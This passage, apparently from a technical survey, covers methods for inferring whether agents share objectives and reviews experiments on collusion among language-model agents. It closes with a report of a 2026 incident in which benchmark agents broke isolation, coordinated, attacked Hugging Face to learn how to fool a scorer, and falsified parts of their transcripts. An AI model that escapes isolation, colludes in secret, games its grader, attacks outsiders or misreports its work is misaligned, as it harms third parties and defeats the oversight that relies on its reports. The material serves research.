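| Direct method | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Two-step method, gap from possible gain | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| MAMQL, adapted to this model | Not run | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL, adapted to this model | Not run | 3.313 |

Regrouping improved all three new methods, and the best of them also took only about 6 minutes, compared with over 100 for the direct method. But even 0.024 is not very precise. If the true levels were spread evenly over the permitted range from −5 to 5, it would correspond to a typical error of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how one defines a random guess, while the distance between a selfish agent and one that weights others equally is only 1.

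The direct method's score of 0.059 from one group is odd, since a single group's behaviour fits almost any altruism levels if rewards can be any size. The extra information probably came from the prior and from limiting rewards to between 0 and 1. According to the appendix to the paper's 2025 preprint, estimates of own rewards became no better than guesses when the prior was nearly uniform. The appendix also reports that the preferred method was stable for $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.5, but that inference became difficult when agents were close to random or deterministic. If an agent always takes its best action, its choices show which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

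In games with four players and six agents, using five of the possible groups was enough to remove much of the ambiguity. Using more groups gave more information but left fewer records for each group.

The other experiment is a version of Overcooked with three chefs, two of whom work each shift. One chef's own reward is for delivering soup, another's is for cooking it, and the third's is for both. Their altruism levels lie between −0.25 and 0, so they range from slightly hostile to selfish. After estimating the chefs' own rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner, gave it an altruism level between −8 and 8, and compared it with a partner that knew the true rewards.

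| | Own-reward error | Error in the remaining chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step method, three groups | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step method, one group | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With three groups, the AI partner behaved almost exactly as it should at every altruism level, although none of the recorded chefs was altruistic. When the partner relied on MAMQL's estimates, raising its altruism level didn't help the other chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was trying to help with a goal the chef didn't have.

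This experiment is good evidence that regrouping reveals what agents want for themselves, but weaker evidence that the method can measure their altruism. The altruism error was 0.008, but if random guesses range from −5 to 5, an observer who assumed every chef was selfish would have had an error below 0.003. An error of 0.008 means that estimates were typically off by at least 0.25, as much as the whole range of the true altruism levels.

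The simulated agents also fit the model's assumptions. They know each other's own rewards, they are equally noisy, and each has the same altruism level towards every partner. The last assumption would be the most worrying for an observer looking for collusion, because two agents that favour only each other have no single altruism level. The method would have to fit their favouritism as a difference in own rewards or as noise. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that treating altruism as independent of context is a simplification. Their method also requires the observer to know the transition probabilities, and the kitchen, with 3,420 states, was the largest that would fit in memory.

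### Discounting that shifts the weights

A group can agree on a weighted sum at the start and stick to it, yet still look as though its weights are changing. This can happen when members discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with a person choosing between work and play, but the same numbers apply to two agents that share a machine. The machine runs one agent's job at each step. The impatient agent has a discount factor of 0.5 and receives a reward of 0.5 when its job runs. The patient agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and receives a reward of 0.3 when its own job runs.

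| Plan | Sum of the two agents' discounted rewards |
|---|---|
| Always run the impatient agent's job | 1.00 |
| Always run the patient agent's job | 3.00 |
| Impatient agent once, then the patient agent forever | 3.20 |
| Impatient agent twice, then the patient agent forever | 3.18 |

With equal weights, the best plan is to run the impatient agent's job once. But if the group applies equal weights again at the next step, the table is the same, so it makes the same choice. It keeps putting off the patient agent's job and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

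Pitis proves that this problem is general. A group can't use fixed weights for members with different discount factors if its preferences satisfy the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, its preferences tomorrow agree with its plans today, and it is indifferent whenever all its members are. It can meet all three requirements by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every step. In the example, the weights become 0.5 and 0.9 after one step, and the group switches to the patient agent's job as planned. After five steps, the impatient agent's weight is $(0.5/0.9)^5$ of the patient agent's, or about 5 per cent.

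This gives an innocent explanation for some records that fail the fixed-weights test. If each day has its own budget and member $i$ discounts by $\gamma_i$, the test becomes

$$v^i_s\ \le\ v^i_t+\frac{\Lambda_t}{\gamma_i^{\,t}}\,p_t\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)\qquad\text{for all } i,s,t.$$

The modified test, derived here from Pitis's rule, is still a linear program for given discount factors. With two members, only the ratio of the factors matters, so the observer can try one ratio after another. The two agents with the budget of 8 fail the original test because A's weight relative to B's has to at least quadruple between the two days. They pass the modified test if B's discount factor is at most a quarter of A's. Their purchases then fit one fixed plan for both days, although no fixed objective for a single day explains them. Such a ratio is easy to find with only two days of data. Over a longer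 record, the weights would have to drift at a constant rate, which is unlikely if the group is merely changing its mind.

Pitis doesn't recommend following the rule forever, because it lets the group's initial preferences govern everything later. The paper suggests letting old weights fade by mixing a little of the original weights back in at each step. If the group mixes in 10 per cent and scales the weights so that the patient agent's stays at 1, the impatient agent's weight settles at 0.2 instead of falling towards zero. An observer who sees weights drift and then level off may be looking at such a group.

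### Beliefs that shift the weights

A group also has reason to change its weights when its members disagree about the future. Suppose a computing agent and a data agent have equal weights and logarithmic utilities. The computing agent thinks a supplier has an 80 per cent chance of working tomorrow, and the data agent thinks the chance is 20 per cent. The group has the same budget whether or not the supplier is working, and it has to plan for both cases.

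An efficient plan maximises the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own probabilities. A member's utility in a given outcome therefore counts in proportion to its weight times the probability it gave that outcome:

$$\mu^i_{\text{after}}\ \propto\ \mu^i_{\text{before}}\times P^i(\text{what happened}).$$

If the supplier is working, the computing agent gets 80 per cent of the budget; otherwise the data agent does. Both prefer this plan to an equal split because each expects to gain from it. If the computing agent gets three such predictions right in a row, its weight grows to 64 times the data agent's. Critch and Russell showed in 2017 that efficient plans shift priority in this way towards the members whose predictions come true.

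Pitis points out that the classic argument for fixed weights, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. One could keep the weights fixed by imposing a single set of probabilities on all the members. This would serve them better than letting them bet against each other if whoever runs the group is better informed than they are, but they might not agree to the plan in advance.

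An observer who has the agents' forecasts can check this explanation. Each change in the relative weights should match the ratio of the probabilities the agents gave to what happened, and the weights shouldn't change on days when the forecasts agreed. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the agents share an objective, because two strangers with equal allowances who bet on the supplier at even odds would end up spending the same amounts as the agents.

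## Experiments and incident records with language-model agents

Nobody seems to have published a group revealed-preference test on language-model agents, though one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from tests of single models, two studies that put a weight on other agents' payoffs, and the records of one large incident. The tests of single models matter because every group test assumes that each member's utility stays the same across observations.

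### Whether a single model chooses consistently

GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores on budget tasks show that a language model can satisfy GARP. But Rawat notes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter, and concludes that they aren't evidence of a stable utility function. In addition, Afriat's theorem is about an agent that chooses from an explicit budget, but tests of language models often treat a prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

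Models also differ in consistency. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) measured Afriat's efficiency index for four models and found that two were more consistent than Llama and Qwen. To check the test's power, the researchers simulated 100 agents that each made 25 random allocations.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. A score of 1 in the table means perfect consistency.

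| What a consistent chooser does | Scores across the twelve models |
|---|---|
| Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Never ranks three portfolios in a circle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |
| Has no favourite letter when both options are the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |

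The first two rows appear to support utility maximisation, but they describe corrected choices. Buchanan and Foster presented each menu twice with the letters swapped and averaged the results, which cancels a model's preference for whichever option comes first. A working agent usually sees its options in only one order. When two options are almost equally good, that order can decide the choice, and a revealed-preference test will count the result as a real preference. An observer should therefore shuffle the order and repeat each choice before concluding that an agent contradicts itself.

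The models also had measurably different attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent, has utility

$$\mu-\beta\,(\mu^2+\sigma^2),$$

and estimated $\beta$ for each model. All the estimates were positive, so every model disliked risk, but they ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. To see what this means, compare a portfolio with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10 to one with a return of 12 and a standard deviation of 35. The riskier one is better if $\beta$ is below about 0.0056. The larger Qwen 3 model, at 0.003, would therefore take it, and GPT-4o, at 0.007, would not.

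They also fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen value of $\beta$, and its choices matched the target closely. This suggests that researchers could fill the gap in the literature by training known utilities into several language models, letting the models spend from shared or separate budgets, and seeing which groups pass each test.

The twelve models all answered without extended reasoning, and newer systems that reason first may choose more consistently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that reasoning models changed their risky choices less than conversational models did when the order or framing of the options changed, and that they came closer to maximising the expected payoff.

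*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) takes an approach that doesn't need prices. It treats an agent as incurring a cost to gather information and then acting on what it has learned. Two sets of inequalities test whether some utility and some cost of information could explain the agent's behaviour. One requires each action to be the best available given the agent's beliefs. The other requires that the agent couldn't do better overall by swapping how it gathers information between situations. As with Afriat's inequalities, passing yields a set of utilities, and the test covers one agent at a time.

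### The weight in the prompt and the weight in behaviour

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, study teams of language-model agents in which some members may form a coalition with its own aim. The team's intended objective $F_n$ is the plain sum of its members' rewards. The coalition's objective is $F_c$, and they model a coalition member as maximising

$$(1-\lambda)\,F_n+\lambda\,F_c.$$

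A member with weight $\lambda=0$ works for the team, and one with $\lambda=1$ works only for the coalition. The *specified* weight is the one the prompt is meant to induce, and the *empirical* weight is the one shown in what the agents write and do. If the specified weight is zero and the empirical weight is positive, the result is called unprompted collusion. If the prompt asks for collusion but little of it appears in the agents' behaviour, it is called attempted collusion.

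In the main task, each agent acts for a software engineer. The agents talk for several rounds, and then each claims one work item from a shared list, or none. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the items claimed. It falls with every duplicate claim and with the items' cost, which depends on each engineer's skills and available hours.

An agent's *regret* is how much more reward it could have got by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition, so it is positive when the coalition's members came closer, on average, to their own best outcomes than the other agents did. Separately, a language model scores the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

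Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, described it neutrally and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They compared this with a control in which all agents shared one public channel, and with a version in which they told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. They tested 19 models, with ten random seeds each.

| Change from the control | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to collude |
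|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The abstract reports that most models show a propensity to collude when given a secret channel. But if the channel had no effect on actions and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of 19 would rise about 32 per cent of the time, and at least 15 only about 1 per cent of the time. The evidence that the instruction has an effect is therefore much more convincing.

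An appendix to the paper reaches a similar conclusion about the private channel, which changed how the agents talked without reliably changing what they did. The channel raised the average collusion score by 0.51 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71) and the average coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval for the advantage ran from −0.52 to 1.19. A follow-up with 50 seeds did find a higher advantage for GPT-4.1-mini, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues had picked that model because its first result was large, and they call this evidence exploratory.

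On 36 transcripts that three people also rated, the collusion score's rank correlation with their median rating was 0.67 for a simple question about whether collusion occurred, but only about 0.4 for two questions about influencing or manipulating others. Some private messages were harmless. In one, an agent with no instruction to collude suggested that the two avoid duplicating work, which serves the team's objective. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the study can't fully separate the effect of this extra room from that of secrecy.

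The study never estimates the empirical $\lambda$ as a number, and regret can't replace it because regret also depends on the coalition's powers. In a hospital task, a coalition was prompted with a specified weight of 1 to reduce the team's reward, even when this hurt the coalition itself. When the coalition included the agent that controls supplies, the team's regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.16 and 0.30. With the same specified weight but only departmental agents in the coalition, it was between 0.13 and 0.20 for the GPT models and 0.07 for Kimi K2.

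A coalition's results also depend on its members' skill. When six Kimi K2 agents played the ticket task with two in a coalition, a plain instruction to maximise the pair's reward raised the pair's advantage more than instructions that urged deception. Letting the pair choose first helped only a little, because the pair left better options unused. In other runs, attempts to manipulate teammates raised the coalition's regret to as much as 2.77 times its usual level, because both members then went for the same task.

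Even if a coalition is perfectly skilled, one choice reveals very little about $\lambda$. Suppose the coalition can follow the team's plan or take an alternative that lowers the team's payoff by 2 and raises its own by 3. It takes the alternative if $3\lambda>2(1-\lambda)$, that is, when $\lambda$ is above 0.4. The team's regret is therefore 0 whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.39, and 2 whether it is 0.41 or 1.

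An auditor could narrow this down by varying the stakes, much as a revealed-preference test varies prices. If the team loses $L$ and the coalition gains $G$ from the alternative, the coalition takes it when $\lambda$ is above $L/(L+G)$. An offer with a loss of 2 and a gain of 8 has a threshold of 0.2. A coalition that accepts this offer but refuses the first one has a weight between 0.2 and 0.4. If it refuses this offer and accepts the first, no fixed weight fits both choices. This test is derived here from the paper's formula. It requires knowing the coalition's objective and its units, which researchers know when they write the prompt themselves but an outside observer usually doesn't.

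Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows which agents belong to the coalition. Without that knowledge, the auditor would have to search over possible coalitions, and if there were enough of them, one would probably show an advantage by chance.

### Weights inferred from the quantities agents choose

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, fit a number to each agent's concern for the others. They used Gemini Pro for every agent and ran each one in a separate session, so no agent could read another's reasoning. With two agents, their model of agent 1's payoff is

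$$V_1=\pi_1+\theta_1\,\pi_2-\frac{\gamma_1}{2}(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the payoffs that the game awards, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the agents' actions, and $\theta_1$ is the weight that agent 1 puts on agent 2's payoff. The last term penalises agent 1 for acting differently from agent 2. If the $\gamma$ terms are zero, these weights work like the altruism levels in the previous section, so the agents share an objective if both weights are positive and their product is 1.

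In one of the two games, two agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent's share is its bid divided by the total of the bids. Each values the whole resource at 2 and pays its bid. In the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. When the agents were told to maximise their profit in the current round only, they moved to the Nash equilibrium. With a different prompt, they lowered their bids and came close to the best joint outcome in three trials of ten rounds each.

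The second prompt, though, told the agents that they would all gain if they lowered their bids together, set this as the goal, and advised matching low bids and punishing high ones. The trials show that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy it has been told about, but they are much weaker evidence that it would choose to cooperate.

The second game has the same form as the server example from earlier, with 15 in place of 12, so agent 1 earns $x_1(15-x_1-x_2)$. Both agents choose 5 in the Nash equilibrium and earn 25 each. If both choose 3.75, they earn about 28.1 each, the highest possible sum. The researchers find the weight from the point where a small change in $x_1$ no longer affects $V_1$. If $\gamma_1=0$, that gives

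$$\theta_1=\frac{15-2x_1-x_2}{x_2}.$$

Agent 1's quantity fell over the first rounds, and the other agent followed. The fitted weights for agent 1 were as follows.

| Agent 1's quantity | Other agent's quantity | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 3.75 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 3.75 | 4 | 0.875 |
| 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 |

Agent 1 chose 3.75 in each of the last three rows, and its fitted weight doubled only because the other agent's quantity fell. Yao and colleagues interpret the rising weight as growing trust, but an agent that had decided to offer 3.75 and wait for a reply would produce the same numbers without changing its attitude.

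The formula also gives only one equation for two unknowns, $\theta_1$ and $\gamma_1$. In the second row, $\theta_1=0.4$ with $\gamma_1=0$ fits as well as $\theta_1=0.6$ with $\gamma_1=1$. The penalty drops out, leaving a single value of $\theta_1$, only when both agents choose the same quantity.

The researchers then made the other agent raise its quantity to 5.625, and agent 1 responded with 5. They explain this with $\theta_1=0$ and $\gamma_1=1$, but a slightly spiteful agent with $\theta_1=-0.11$ and no penalty would have done the same. So would an agent that simply returned to the Nash quantity as a punishment. When the other agent then dropped to 2.5, agent 1 went back to 3.75, and the paper reports $\theta_1=1$ and $\gamma_1=0$. Those values don't satisfy its own equation at these quantities, which with no penalty would require a weight of 2. They would be right if agent 1 expected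 the other to return to 3.75. (These alternatives are calculated here from the printed formula.)

Behaviour near the end is the best evidence against a real concern for the other agent. In round 9 one agent chose 4.5 against 3.75, which gives a weight of 0.6. In the final round an agent chose 5.25, exactly the selfish best response to 4.5. An agent that cared only about its own total, and cooperated so that the other would too, would have stopped cooperating at about this point, while one that valued both payoffs equally would have had no reason to stop. The paper's rule for how $\theta$ changes accounts for this decline by multiplying the weight by the share of rounds remaining. But that rule keeps the weight below 1 after the first round, and the weight reached 1 in round 5.

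This study assumes that agents put a weight on each other's payoffs and calculates what that weight would have to be. It doesn't test that assumption against the alternative that the agents are selfish but plan ahead. Its advantage over most methods in earlier sections is that the researchers set the payoffs, so the units are known. They could test the assumption with the same setup by hiding the number of rounds from some agents, or by asking for a final choice that the other agent can't respond to.

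Some results don't fit any simple payoff function. With more than two agents, cooperation broke down when the agents saw only the total quantity, even though the total is all they need to calculate their own payoffs. Cooperation also ended abruptly once the agents' valuations of the good differed enough. Both results suggest the agents were following a rule about fairness, such as matching what the others do. Their written reasoning often mentioned fairness too.

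### High prices without a shared objective

The same game describes two sellers that each choose how much to produce, with no costs and a market price of 15 minus their total output. When both agents cut production from 5 to 3.75, the price rises from 5 to 7.5. Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which language-model agents reached higher prices than expected under competition. They also cite experiments in which agents behaved so inconsistently that their choices looked closer to random than strategic.

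Each agent in these experiments had instructions to maximise its own total, and repeated play gives selfish agents a reason not to undercut each other. A joint high price therefore doesn't show that the agents share an objective, even though a single owner of both sellers would choose the same price. A competition authority may not care whether the objective is shared, since customers pay the same price either way, but the difference matters for predicting what happens when the game ends or one seller changes.

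Suppose one of the two cooperating sellers is replaced by a program that always makes the selfish best response, while the other keeps producing 3.75.

| Pair | Quantities | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3.75, 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1, 28.1 |
| One cooperates, one responds selfishly | 3.75, 5.625 | 5.625 | 21.1, 31.6 |
| Both respond selfishly | 5, 5 | 5 | 25, 25 |

In this calculation, a single selfish program removes three quarters of the increase in price. If the cooperative seller then retaliates, as the Gemini agent did, the rest disappears too. Mixing different models or algorithms in a market could therefore make high prices less stable. But a mixture can also sustain high prices if every program avoids undercutting the others as long as they do the same. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing how each program responds to the others, not just that the models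 differ.

### Copies of one model

Agents built on the same model can look coordinated because they are alike. Suppose several copies of a model have the same instructions and equal allowances, and each copy's spending satisfies GARP. If the copies respond in the same way, they all buy the same bundle on any given day. The utility numbers and multipliers that fit one copy's choices then fit every copy's choices, so the group satisfies the fixed-weights inequalities with a shared multiplier on each day.

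The copies therefore pass the strictest of the four group tests without communicating or caring about each other. (This result is derived here directly from the inequalities.) An observer can break the pattern by varying the copies' allowances separately or giving them different tasks.

Copies of a model also share quirks unrelated to their goals. Several of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested nearly always chose the same letter when both options were the same portfolio. Two copies of such a model would agree almost every time, while two unbiased choosers would agree half the time. Shuffling the options separately for each agent removes this kind of agreement.

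Similar reasoning can have the same effect. The Gemini agents didn't know each other's valuations, and Yao and colleagues found that each assumed the other was in the same position. When that assumption is true, two copies can independently work out the same cooperative quantity.

Experiments on one model can use controls to account for similarity between its copies. Most of the teams that Nakamura and colleagues studied consisted of copies of a single model, but so did the control teams without a private channel. Any similarity between copies was therefore present in both groups, so comparing them isolates the channel's effect.

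### Measuring dependence between agents

Some coordination shows only in how the agents' choices fit together. Suppose a coin toss decides each day which of two sellers charges a high price and which charges a low one. Each seller's own prices look random, just as they would if each seller tossed its own coin. But the two never charge a low price on the same day, which would happen on about a quarter of days if they were independent. A test that looks at each seller's prices separately can't detect this arrangement, however many days it covers.

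*Mutual information* measures this kind of dependence. For two agents' choices $X$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)},$$

which is zero when the choices are independent. In the example it equals 1 bit, because knowing one seller's price tells the observer the other's.

Checking every pair of agents can still miss dependence among three or more. Suppose agents A and B each toss a fair coin, and C charges a high price exactly when the tosses differ. Any two of the three are independent, so every pair has zero mutual information. But A and B together predict C perfectly, so they share 1 bit of mutual information with C. Information theorists call this *synergy*, and an observer can only find it by examining all three agents together.

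Dependence can come from a shared cause. If both sellers raise prices whenever their supplier does, their prices are dependent even if neither watches the other. The observer should then group the days by supplier price, measure mutual information within each group, and average the results. For copies of one model, the prompt, the order of options and the model version can all act as shared causes.

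Short records also exaggerate dependence. With two possible prices and 50 days, two independent sellers that each charge the high price half the time will show about 0.014 bits of dependence on average, by chance. A standard remedy is to shuffle the days in one seller's record many times and see how often the shuffled records show as much dependence as the real one. If prices drift over time, the observer has to shuffle in blocks, or the drift will look like coordination.

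Even strong dependence between agents' choices doesn't show what the agents want. If one agent sees another's choice and always does the opposite to spite it, the mutual information between their choices can also be 1 bit. Agents with a common objective may have no mutual information between their choices, for example if each agent always spends an agreed share of the budget.

### The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face

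The largest record of language-model agents acting together comes from an incident in which agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

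According to their account, many of the agents had tasks impossible to complete in the intended way, and these agents shared the objective of finding a general way to fool the automated scorer. METR concludes that the attack seemed motivated mainly by a wish to learn how the scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal answers.

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the main message board, containing more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. They estimate that the transcripts cover slightly over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

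To study why agents joined, they took the 100 agents that began to participate in the busiest hour and had AI agents label the reasons in each transcript. An agent could have several labels, including these:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
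| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The labels alone are weak evidence for METR's ranking of motives, because nearly as many agents were looking for solutions or past attempts as for information about the scorer. Past attempts could have helped agents learn about the scorer, so the two categories overlap. The investigators say they didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully. Agents that joined in the busiest hour may also have had different reasons from those that started the attack.

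The agents' situation gives better support. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. An agent with that belief would have had little use for more answers, but would have valued details of the scorer.

The belief was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. An observer who knew the real scoring rule and saw only the agents' actions would have concluded that they weren't trying to pass. The agents' written reasoning showed which options they thought they had. No revealed-preference test could have recovered those beliefs from their actions alone.

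In the records, several agents also ran experiments that were likely to end their own attempts in order to send information back to the group. They seem to have put a positive weight on the other agents' success, but some had already concluded that their own chances were close to zero, so even a small weight could explain their choice. If an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing and expects its experiment to produce one extra pass among the others, any weight above 0.02 on the others' success makes the experiment worthwhile. Another agent dropped a similar experiment shortly before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its own task too high for what the group would learn.

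A weighted sum isn't needed to explain most of the cooperation. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that faced the same obstacle, so agents that cared only about their own scores had a reason to work on it together, much like the two agents with separate budgets that both bought data for a common store. Only 21 of the 100 agents received the label for helping peers, which is consistent with this explanation, though the labels covered only reasons that the agents wrote down. Training may also have contributed. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the investigation didn't cover how this affected them.

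The messages showed who was directing the work, which member weights can't show. During its active periods, one agent sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents took over as the main coordinators once the attack began.

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR observes that agents often understood very terse messages from each other immediately, which similarity between copies may explain. Similarity can't explain all of their joint behaviour, because the agents also divided up tasks, replied to each other by name and built on each other's results.

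METR is confident about the scale of the communication but more cautious about motives. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them and caught those agents making errors. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small sections that the agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were obvious tests.

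Many agents stopped abruptly early on July 12, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Most of them never submitted a final answer. So for many of the agents that mattered most, there is no record of whether they chose to use the group's methods to pass their own task or to give up their run for the others. That choice would have shown most directly what each agent wanted.
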